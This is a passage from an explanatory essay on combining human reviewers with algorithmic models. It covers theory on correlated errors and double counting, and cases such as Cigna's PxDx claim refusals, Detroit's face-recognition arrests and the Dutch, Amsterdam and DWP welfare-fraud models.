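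In the mathematics of Steyvers and colleagues, the strength of two equally accurate parties' combined evidence grows with the same factor, √(2/(1 + r)), so there is some gain whenever the correlation r is below 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a far stricter limit. They argue that no rule for merging two parties' answers and confidence levels can beat the better party once the correlation between the parties' mistakes reaches a threshold. For two equally accurate parties, they put the threshold at roughly the parties' accuracy, or about 0.8 if each is right 80% of the time.

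There are good reasons to doubt this limit. According to a footnote in the paper, the approximation is exact only when accuracy is close to 50%. At 80% accuracy, the formula behind it gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Another of the paper's formulas implies that two parties who guess at random, with unrelated errors, could together be right 75% of the time. The full derivations are in an extended version.

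The paper's data are more useful than its threshold. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with an image model, merging the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in pairs below the threshold. In the other pairs the average gain was 0.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. These results support the milder conclusion that shared mistakes reduce the gain. Guo, Wu and Yiu also exclude discussion that produces new answers, so even a correct threshold would not apply when a reviewer and a model exchange reasons.

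### When nobody knows how good a source is

An organisation may know much less about its reviewer's reliability than about its model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which a person knows how accurate their own estimate is but not how closely the AI's estimate follows the truth. If the person did know, any AI estimate containing new information would help. Without that knowledge, the person needs a way of using the AI that can't turn out worse than ignoring it.

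Byun and Wilder proved that such a method exists if the AI's estimate has at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the two parties' errors are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, meaning that when one party guesses too high, the other tends to guess too low. The result still holds if the parties swap roles, so it also covers a lender that trusts its model and is unsure about its reviewer.

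If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed improvement in squared error exists only when

γ < δ × N

γ is the largest covariance between the model's and the reviewer's errors that the lender can't rule out, and δ is the smallest covariance between the reviewer's estimate and the truth that the lender can't rule out. N is the share of the variation in the model's estimates that is error. A more accurate model has a smaller N, so the reviewer can share fewer of the model's errors before the guarantee fails.

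To see which case is common, Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of results from 43 social science experiments. They also tried various prompts to make the models reason differently from people, but only one prompt, on one of the two tasks, made the correlation negative.

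The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how much people and models think alike. The human forecasts on those questions had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would score by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, so the data or their scaling may be unusual. Luck also makes errors correlated. If a borrower falls ill a year after receiving a loan and defaults, a model and a reviewer who expected repayment are both wrong, even if they used entirely different information. People forecasting public events can also read much the same sources as a language model, unlike a reviewer who has just spoken to the applicant.

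### Why no fixed rule is safe everywhere

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule for combining the two opinions is safe in general if the lender has not studied how they relate. The proof assumes that each party gives calibrated probabilities, so that events it rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. The rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, always in the same way, and its score is the share of correct answers. Any rule that does at least as well as the *less* accurate party in every possible setting must, in effect, always follow the same party.

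A made-up group of 350 applicants shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Model's estimate that the applicant will repay | Reviewer's estimate | Number of applicants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 270 | All repay |
| 90% | 40% | 30 | All default |
| 40% | 90% | 30 | All default |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | All repay |

Both the model and the reviewer are calibrated. Of the 300 applicants to whom each gives 90%, 270 repay, and of the 50 to whom each gives 40%, 20 repay. Alone, each predicts 300 outcomes correctly. If the lender averages their estimates, or follows whichever is more confident, it predicts repayment every time they disagree and gets 270 right. A lender that had studied past disagreements would know that the applicants they disagree about default, and it would get 330 right by refusing them.

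The theorem is a worst-case result showing that every such rule fails in at least one setting, but a particular lender may not be in that setting. The theorem also counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas in the loan example a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. It is useful in practice because it shows what a lender needs to know. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods rely either on some independence between the parties or on data about how their predictions and the outcomes are related. An organisation can't guarantee that its reviewer and model are independent, so it needs the data.

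The theorem allows one exception, for a party who is calibrated and completely certain. The lender can then follow the model except when the reviewer is certain that it is wrong, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the reviewer may be right much less often than that when the model disagrees. The exception doesn't cover the painter, since 10% of applicants with a one-off cause still default.

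Conversation can achieve more than a fixed rule. In *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), parties with different information repeatedly share and revise their predictions. Under certain conditions, the result is at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses everything both parties know. The conditions are demanding because both parties must stay calibrated throughout the exchange, and one guarantee allows up to 100 rounds to bring their predictions within 0.1 of each other on 90% of days. A hiring manager who glances at a score once is not taking part in this kind of exchange.

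### Measuring what existing decisions leave out

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure that organisations could estimate from past cases. If D stands for the decisions that one party has already made and V for some further information, the measure is

R(D, V) − R(D)

where R is the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with what is in the brackets. D can be the model's predictions and V the reviewer's judgements, or the other way round.

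This measure compares the reviewer's information with the model's *decisions*, whereas marginal value compares it with the model's *inputs*. A fact that the model had but used poorly therefore still counts as something the reviewer could add. For example, a reviewer with the same inputs as the model would score above 0 if they spotted the pattern in the missed payments. A high score shows that the decisions could be improved, but not whether the lender should telephone applicants or improve its model.

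Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the outcome to predict. Radiologists' written reports contained information missing from each of five models' predictions, and vice versa. They also analysed a study in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they made poor use of the predictions.

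An experiment with 421 people who estimated house prices found a similar gap. The researchers disguised two features so that participants couldn't interpret them, then built two equally accurate models, only one of which used those features. By the researchers' measure, the model that used them offered more than twice as much information that people lacked (4.61% against 2.00%, in percentage error). But it reduced participants' errors by only slightly more, 6.24 percentage points against 5.96. The difference widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when the screen highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. The extra information came from the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well reviewers use facts of their own. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) later trained a language model to find what existing decisions had missed, using complementary information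 as the reward.

To estimate the measure, an organisation trains one statistical model on past decisions and another on the same decisions plus the extra information, then compares the payoffs from acting on each. Both models need known outcomes, which the lender doesn't have for applicants it refused, including nearly everyone with a record like the house painter's. Unless it lends to some of them anyway, it will struggle to find out whether its reviewers are right 80% of the time or 60%.

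## What goes wrong when reviewers see only the model's inputs

Same-input review adds little, and a lender that keeps it as a precaution can do harm, because a second look at the same file can make people more confident in a decision without giving them any new reason to be.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting means treating two estimates based on the same evidence as separate evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that an applicant will repay, and people who repay are four times as likely as people who default to have a file like this applicant's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the starting odds by four, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The model uses the same file and also estimates 80%. If the reviewer treats the model's score as separate evidence, they multiply by four again and get 16 to 1, or 94%, although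 the right answer is still 80%.

In the earlier loan example, lending was profitable only when the risk of default was below 20%, so this loan, with a risk of 20%, would just break even. But the reviewer puts the risk at about 6% and expects to earn 0.7 units.

Counting the same evidence twice can also reverse a conclusion when the event is rare. Suppose one benefit claim in ten is fraudulent, and a certain file is four times as likely to come from a fraudulent claim as from an honest one. The file raises the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 4:9, or a 31% probability. An official who counts it twice gets odds of 16:9, or 64%, and wrongly concludes that the claim is probably fraudulent.

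The score can still be useful to someone who has read the file. The model may have learned from past cases how similar ones usually turn out, and a score that matches the reviewer's own judgment makes it less likely that the reviewer misread something. But when both judgments rest on the same file, their agreement doesn't make the evidence in it any stronger. Reviewers can allow for this only if they know what went into the score, and the child-abuse hotline screeners mentioned earlier did not know.

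### How overlap changes the best arrangement

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, uses the pool of clues described earlier to model when this mistake outweighs the help an AI gives. In the model, the human knows how reliable both they and the AI are but treats the two sets of information as unrelated, an error economists call correlation neglect. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has, so if the AI uses ten clues and the human has six of them, the overlap is 60%.

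Precision here means one divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher number is better. Let g be the precision of general knowledge about such cases, h that of the human's information, a that of the AI's, and λ the overlap. The average squared error of a human who uses the AI and double counts is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = g + h + a

The first term is the error the human would have if the two sources really were separate. The second is the extra error from overlap, because shared clues add no new information and the human gives them too much weight. The human alone has an error of 1/(g + h), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(g + a).

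When a reviewer sees only the model's inputs, the reviewer's information and the model's overlap completely. If g, h and a are all 1, the model and the reviewer each have an error of 0.50 on their own. A reviewer who combines the two estimates has an error of 1/3 + 2/9, or about 0.56, which is worse than either estimate alone.

With less overlap, the best arrangement depends on how precise the AI is. The table gives the AI precision at which each arrangement has the smallest error, using the paper's illustrative settings, with g and h both 1.

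| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human using the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50%, most of the AI's clues are new to the human, so even someone who combines them carelessly does better with the AI than without it. Above 50%, a weak AI mostly repeats what the human knows, and double counting reduces accuracy more than the few new clues improve it. The organisation should then withhold the AI's output until the AI improves. At high overlap (above 75% with these settings), the combination is never best, however good the AI is, and the organisation should use whichever party is more accurate.

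The last column depends on the assumption that people never learn to correct for overlap. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it, and using the AI alone would never be the best choice.

The paper also argues that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of source. For example, a lender who gets a better credit model that reads the same bank records has the same overlap as before. Telephoning the house painter does not reduce the overlap if the reviewer also reads all the records, because she still has all the information behind the score. She gains from the call, but in the paper's model she would do best not to see the score. This assumes that she interprets the records as well as the AI does, which is optimistic when the AI has been trained on thousands of past loans.

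The results are theoretical, and the researchers did not measure overlap in any real workplace. They base their assumption about double counting on earlier experiments, including one with radiologists. Ignoring the overlap completely is an extreme case, and a reviewer who partly allowed for it would do less damage.

### Errors that both parties inherit

If the file is wrong, the model and the reviewer can make the same mistake even when both reason well. Suppose the painter's bank recorded a payment as missed when she had paid on time. The model lowers her score, and the reviewer sees the entry and agrees. If 5% of such entries are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is still 5% after they agree, because both would have reacted to a false entry just as they would to a true one. A receipt from the painter could change that figure.

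A model can also repeat mistakes in the past decisions it was trained on. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, explains that the developers compared past applications classed as correct with others classed as incorrect. The more a new application resembled those classed as incorrect, the higher its score. If prejudice or carelessness had affected the old classifications, it would also have affected the new scores. One of the model's several dozen risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

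The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster. The civil servant had the application and knew that the model had selected it, but was not told why. A civil servant who noticed a missing signature could not tell whether it had already raised the score. If it had, treating the score and the missing signature as separate signs of fraud would have counted the same evidence twice.

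The parents could have corrected some of these errors, and the authorities asked them for further evidence. But according to Amnesty International, the authorities consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing, so parents did not know what to send. The authorities had stopped paying parents as soon as the model selected them.

The government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing because the answer to the citizenship question contributed to the score. The tax authorities also described the model as a way to monitor inaccuracy rather than as fraud detection. The cabinet, which resigned over the scandal in January 2021, did admit that parents with foreign or dual nationality were more likely to be investigated.

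The model was only one cause of the scandal, as Amnesty stresses, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Under the rules at the time, officials could reclaim everything a family had received if a signature was missing, and the authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection. A civil servant who knew the reasons for a score might still have applied those rules and reached the same result. The case is strong evidence that a manual review can fail to correct a model's errors, but it doesn't show how many families a better-informed reviewer would have spared.

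### Reviewers with no separate reason to disagree

Automation bias is easier to understand from the reviewer's position, because accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, but an override needs a reason that would satisfy a manager. A reviewer who has only the bank records has to claim that she understands them better than the software her employer bought to assess them, whereas one who has telephoned the painter can write that the painter was in hospital in April.

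Deferring to the model may be sensible in each case. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the model is right 69% of the time. A reviewer who knew this and had no other information would do best to accept every recommendation. She would catch none of the model's mistakes and would have little reason to keep reading the files.

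The hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who rejected the red-rated candidates after a glance, similarly had the tool's ratings and the candidates' answers but no CVs. The manager had been told in training to review every score. Employers defended such processes by saying that managers were required to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO replied that employers could not consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

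A manager who carefully reviews only the candidates rated green may notice that the tool has overrated someone, but will not find the good candidate it rated red. As with refused loans, the employer is unlikely to discover that mistake later. The ICO points out that some candidates may therefore get real human consideration while others in the same hiring round do not. It also did not count specialists' work on designing the scoring as human consideration, because that work ends before anyone makes a decision about a real candidate.

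The manager barely looked at the red candidates' answers, so the number of applications and the order in which people read them probably matter at least as much as the missing CVs. Information that only reviewers see gives them a reason to disagree with the model, but the employer also has to give them time to find that reason.

Explaining the score is a common remedy, but *A Bayesian Framework* reports in its survey of earlier experiments that explanations did not appear to reduce over-reliance on AI, and may have increased it in some studies. An explanation can help a reviewer notice that the model has misread something, but one based on the model's own inputs adds no new fact about the person.

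### Signatures that add no check

Other people also rely on the review. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of insurance claims, and the insurer believes its reviewers catch four out of five of these errors. The insurer accepts the model because it expects only 1% of claims to be wrongly refused. If the reviewers sign everything, the actual figure is 5%, and without reviewers the insurer might have insisted on a better model. Customers may also be less likely to appeal when they believe a professional has considered their case, and if something goes wrong, the person who signed can take the blame.

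The best-documented example is Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, which checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs it off. Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period.

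According to former Cigna employees, the company's doctors signed claim refusals in batches without seeing patient records. Two of its former doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. A doctor in this position may have less information about a patient than was available to the software, and has no basis for judging whether the patient needed the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody lost care, because the reviews take place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that reviewing each small claim properly costs more than many of the claims are worth and would require many more doctors. This is a reasonable argument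 for automating small claims, but it does not justify having a doctor sign refusals that no doctor has considered.

Patients sued Cigna in California over PxDx. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna had promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that its doctors kept that promise when they used PxDx. The judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not read the policy as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also remarked that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spent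 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the court had to assume that most of the allegations were true. It dismissed part of the case and accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and rejected most of the allegations, but admitted using the process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so no trial had yet tested the allegations.

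One patient's appeal shows what a fuller review could add. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified because he risked bone fractures without treatment, and Cigna paid. The independent doctor had information that the matching list did not use, but the second Cigna doctor had also cited the records and still reached the wrong decision. Few patients get this far, and ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

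### What a same-input reviewer can catch

A reviewer who reads the same bank statement as the software can still catch the software's reading mistakes. Suppose the software misreads one statement in 20, and a careful reviewer also misreads one in 20, for unrelated reasons. Both will misread the same statement only once in 400, so comparing their readings would reveal 19 out of every 20 of the software's mistakes. For this to work, the reviewer must read the original statement, preferably before seeing the software's figures, because a reviewer who sees only those figures will inherit any errors in them.

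A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can also notice when the system has misapplied a rule. If the lender's policy is to ignore missed payments more than six years old, and the recommendation counts one from eight years ago, anyone with the policy and the dates can correct it. Reviewers need only general knowledge to suspect implausible figures, such as a house painter's recorded income of £210,000 a month, which probably has a misplaced decimal point. These checks cost less than telephoning every applicant and require no further personal data.

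Reviewing only the model's inputs is enough when the file, if accurate, contains what is needed to decide the case and the reviewer can tell from it whether the recommendation is right. Someone also has to make sure the underlying records are reliable, because the reviewer cannot do so from the file. The reviewer also needs enough time for every case, including those the model has marked for refusal.

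According to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. A reviewer with only the claim form can confirm that a code is missing or invalid, but cannot tell whether the patient needed a test, because that depends on symptoms and medical history. The reviewer would have to get those from the patient's records or doctor.

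## When extra information is independent of the model

A reviewer who obtains a patient's records or telephones a loan applicant learns things the model did not use. But information can be new to the model and still lead the reviewer into the same mistakes. To give an independent check, it has to meet three requirements:

- it comes from a different source, so an error in the model's data would not also appear in it;
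- the model's output did not influence how anyone gathered or interpreted it;
- its errors do not tend to coincide with the model's.

Whether the reviewer and the model make errors on the same cases matters most, because a second opinion helps less as their errors become more correlated. An organisation can measure this only after it learns the outcomes of many cases. It can check the information's source and the model's influence on it straight away, by tracing where a document came from and asking what the person who gathered it had already seen.

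| Information the reviewer relies on | Different source? | Free of the model's influence? | Unrelated errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness picks out the person a face-recognition search selected | Yes | No | No |
| An investigator questions only flagged claimants and finds irregularities | Yes | No | Depends how clear the finding is |
| A second document comes from the database the model used | No | Yes | No |
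| The reviewer knows the neighbourhood, and the model used the postcode | Yes | Yes | No |
| A language model summarises the applicant's interview | Yes | Depends what else it was given | Depends on the system |

### A line-up after a face-recognition search

Police give a face-recognition program a picture of an unknown culprit, and it searches a database, often of mug shots, for similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong, however good the picture. The person it finds may still look a lot like the culprit, because the program selects for resemblance. Detectives then put that person's photograph among others and ask a witness to pick out the culprit.

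The witness's memory is a separate source from the database, but the program determined whose photograph the witness would see, and a resemblance that caused a false match can also mislead the witness. A line-up can therefore add little evidence after a search for lookalikes, as some invented figures show. Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If an innocent man came under suspicion for a reason unrelated to his looks, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time, so a pick would raise the chance of guilt to about 88%. If he came under suspicion because he resembles the culprit, they might pick him 60% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance to only about 54%.

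Robert Williams sued Detroit in 2021 over a wrongful arrest that followed a face-recognition search. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, a summary by the civil liberties group whose lawyers helped to represent him, blames a "rigged lineup" for each wrongful arrest Detroit police have made using the technology. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. Under the agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), police have to go through these steps:

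1. Two examiners and a supervisor approve the match, and their report warns that it does not identify anyone.
2. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor makes sure there is an independent basis, supported by reliable evidence, for believing that the suspect committed the crime. A match alone does not count.
3. The witness, who must have seen the culprit in person, first recounts the incident to show that they remember it.
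4. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. None of them may come from the face-recognition search, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
5. The witness records how confident they are.
6. Before an arrest or a warrant request, investigators find additional independent evidence, since a match and a line-up pick are not enough even together. Two commanding officers approve in writing.

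Showing the photographs "blind" stops the officer from giving hints, but a lookalike will still resemble the culprit in a different photograph. Requiring other evidence is a stronger safeguard. Detroit's new policy gives mobile phone data and DNA as examples, and similar faces don't make either more likely to be wrong. But the policy also lists eyewitness testimony, which can depend on resemblance.

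In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit police say their policy includes "three independent sign offs" on a facial recognition match. By the three requirements above, the sign-offs are not independent of the program or of one another, because all three people compare the same pictures. These reviewers can reject a poor match, but they can't tell a very good lookalike from the culprit.

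Maryland has put a similar rule into law. A match there can help justify an arrest only alongside "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to specify that a line-up held after a search does not qualify, because a false match will often bias the people who make later identifications.

Rules like these help only if officers follow them. In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 75 police departments that used face recognition. According to Biometric Update, only 23 provided records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and 15 of those had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these cases broke the departments' own policies, according to the AI Incident Database. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*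 describes several in which officers relied on their own view that the faces matched, or showed witnesses the suspect's photograph.

The 23 departments are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the practice is nationally. Fortune (2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of the eight confirmed wrongful arrests in the Post's reporting, and failed to collect key evidence in five. An alibi is a good independent check because it does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

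The ACLU of Georgia now counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests nationwide, including cases from New York and Florida in 2025. Those cases don't show whether Detroit is keeping to its agreement, which the federal court can enforce until June 2028. The city also agreed to audit its earlier arrests back to 2017 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

### Investigators who question only flagged claimants

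Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can request an applicant's bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations that the Pulitzer Center republished. These checks give them a lot of information that no scoring model has. But if they investigate this closely only when a model has flagged someone, they can easily misjudge what they find.

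Suppose one flagged claimant in five is committing fraud. A quick routine check finds an irregularity in 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, so an irregularity raises the chance of fraud from 20% to 60%. A thorough investigation finds one in 90% of fraudulent claims and 60% of honest ones, because most people's paperwork has some gap. After a thorough investigation, an irregularity raises the chance of fraud to only 27%, but an investigator who is used to routine checks may still assume it is 60%.

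This matters less when the finding is clear. An undeclared second salary is strong evidence regardless of why the investigator looked for it, whereas a missing receipt could have many explanations.

The findings can also make the model look better than it is. If investigators find irregularities in 60 of 100 flagged claims, the office may credit the model with 60 successes, although 100 randomly chosen claims might have produced just as many. The records may then be used to build the next version of the model. According to Vice, Amnesty International described a similar problem in a Dutch police project that flagged cars, where police recorded their investigations of flagged cars under "mobile banditry" even when the flag had been wrong.

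Like the Dutch childcare benefits model, Amsterdam's Smart Check model learned from past decisions, in this case about 3,400 investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If the model learned the investigators' errors, the same investigators would then confirm its mistaken flags.

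### Copied records and familiar postcodes

A lender's model uses the house painter's bank records, and the reviewer orders a report from a credit agency. The model has never used the report, but if the agency got its list of missed payments from the bank, a payment that the bank wrongly recorded as missed will appear in both. A useful test is whether correcting the original entry would also change the second document. If it would, the two documents count as one source for that fact. The report may still be a separate source for other facts, such as a loan from a different bank.

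Knowledge of a neighbourhood can pass that test and still fail as a check. Suppose the model lowers the painter's score because many borrowers in her postcode default. The reviewer has worked there for years and believes people there don't pay their debts, though she has seen neither the score nor the default figures. She formed this view independently, but she and the model will both misjudge the reliable borrowers who live there. If she then lowers her estimate because of the area, she counts the neighbourhood twice. It would be more useful for her to learn something that distinguishes the painter from her neighbours.

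Smart Check's designers avoided using postcodes in the model because they can stand in for ethnic group. A reviewer who can see the address could bring the same problem back by marking applicants down for where they live, and inspecting the model would not reveal it.

### When a language model summarises the interview

When someone else conducted the interview, the reviewer may be relying on a language model's summary of the recording. The applicant is still a separate source, but the reviewer depends on software for an account of what she said. A summary might reduce "I was in hospital in April and I'm back at work" to "applicant reports health problems and irregular income", which makes a past problem sound ongoing.

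In the earlier loan example, a call that identified the cause of the missed payments correctly 90% of the time would be worth 0.15 units per applicant. If the summary reverses the cause in a random 10% of calls, the reviewer is right only 82% of the time, and the value falls by more than half, to 0.07.

Errors that make the summary agree with the model's assessment are worse than random ones. If the summariser also receives the credit score, it may select the remarks that fit the score. Even without the score, if the lender uses the same language model to write the summary and assess the application, that model may overlook the same kind of explanation in both tasks. The reviewer would then see two documents that agree and have no sign that anything was missing.

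The lender can reduce these risks by giving the summariser only the recording and letting the reviewer listen to the parts that matter. Staff can also compare a random sample of summaries with the recordings, paying most attention to facts that could have changed the decision. Listening uses up some of the time the summaries save. A transcript also makes it easy to feed the interview into the scoring model, and then the interview is no longer information that only the reviewer has.

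### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

A reviewer who knows that the model recommends refusal may question the painter more sceptically and give less weight to her answers. To prevent this, the lender can withhold the score at first. The reviewer reads the file, phones the painter, and enters a provisional decision with her main reason and how sure she is. The software locks that entry before displaying the score. The reviewer then makes the final decision and explains any change, and the lender keeps both versions.

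The order matters because a reviewer who sees the score before the call can't undo its influence by writing down her opinion afterwards. Detroit similarly requires witnesses to recount the incident before they see any photographs. The locked entries also show the lender how its reviewers' judgements differ from the model's scores, which it needs to know to combine the two well. Judging first doesn't remove the influence of a copied document or a shared prejudice about a postcode, because either would already affect the reviewer's first judgement.

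The main drawback of having reviewers judge each application before they see the score is the time it takes. A lender with 1,000 applications a week that allows ten minutes for each first judgement needs about 167 hours of work, or more than four full-time reviewers. Some reviewers will also stick to their first answer when the score is right and they are wrong, or enter a careless answer because they expect the score to decide the case. Without the score, reviewers also have no warning about which entries in a long file deserve a second look.

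Reviewing only the 100 applications that the model marks for refusal would take about 17 hours. But then every reviewer would know the model's recommendation as soon as a case arrived, even with the score hidden.

### Hiding which cases the model flagged

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deals with this by mixing other cases in with the high-risk ones. People who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a model estimates the risk that each request is fraudulent. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee reviews all the available and relevant information for each high-risk request and approves or declines the advance. The employee also receives requests from a randomly selected control group. The referral contains no risk rating, and the DWP does not tell the employee that a model produced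 it.

Hiding the flags from employees also makes it easier to evaluate the model. Based on employees' decisions, the DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If employees had known which requests were flagged, they might have looked harder for fraud in those and inflated the figure.

Employees' decisions have also revealed faults in the model. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but that employees were equally likely to reject referred requests from either group. The model also referred some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The DWP said it would retrain the model.

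This is encouraging evidence that the employees were not just following the flags, but it comes from the DWP's own account, which does not compare them with employees who could see the flags. The only measure of fraud is what the employees decided, and the model learned from past outcomes of the same process, so the figures would not reveal mistakes that the employees and the model share. The DWP has not published how many random cases it mixes in. If there are very few, an employee can reasonably assume that any referral is suspicious.

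The campaign group Foxglove found a similar arrangement for another DWP algorithm after a three-year investigation. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of caseworkers' reviews, but criticised the DWP for not publishing this before introducing the system. The DWP is now testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make the decisions, but does not specify whether they will know why a claim reached them.

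Hiding flags also throws away information. Suppose 30% of flagged requests and 10% of random ones are fraudulent, and employees receive equal numbers of each. Without the flag, they have to assume a 20% chance of fraud for every request, which is too high for the random ones and too low for the flagged ones. They also lose specific leads. A model might flag a request because a dozen others use the same bank account, which an employee who sees one request at a time would never notice. An office could keep some of these leads by having employees check every request for a shared bank account, or by revealing the reason for the flag after they make a first judgement.

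Claimants bear some of the burden. Flagged requests that employees approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. People in the control group presumably wait about as long, though nothing in their claims raised suspicion. That delay can matter to someone who needs the advance to pay bills.

There may also be a legal difficulty. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer is expected to understand the system's logic, outputs and limitations, which is hard for someone who doesn't know that a system was involved. The DWP can answer that the model only selects requests for checking and the employee decides from the evidence. That answer is reasonable if the employee assesses the evidence afresh, and the random cases are the best way to check whether they do.

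### Dividing gathering from deciding

An organisation can also have one person gather the information without seeing the score and another make the decision. Detroit's line-up rules divide the work this way. The officer who shows the photographs does not know who the suspect is, and the lead investigator does not help show them.

In its 2023 pilot, Amsterdam divided the review of flagged applications among three people but did not hide the model's flags. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of public algorithms, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. A second investigated it and gave an opinion, and an employee from another department made the final decision. The city trained staff to use the model's information and gave them instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

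Three people don't check a case independently if each passes a conclusion to the next. The investigator in Amsterdam knew that a colleague had thought the application suspicious, and the decision-maker had the investigator's opinion. To keep the stages separate, the investigator would have had to pass on the bank statements and the applicant's answers without an opinion, and to investigate some unflagged applications in the same way.

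The pilot can't show whether dividing the work helped. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city abandoned it in November 2023 after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports, which co-produced the article, says in its account of the methods that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

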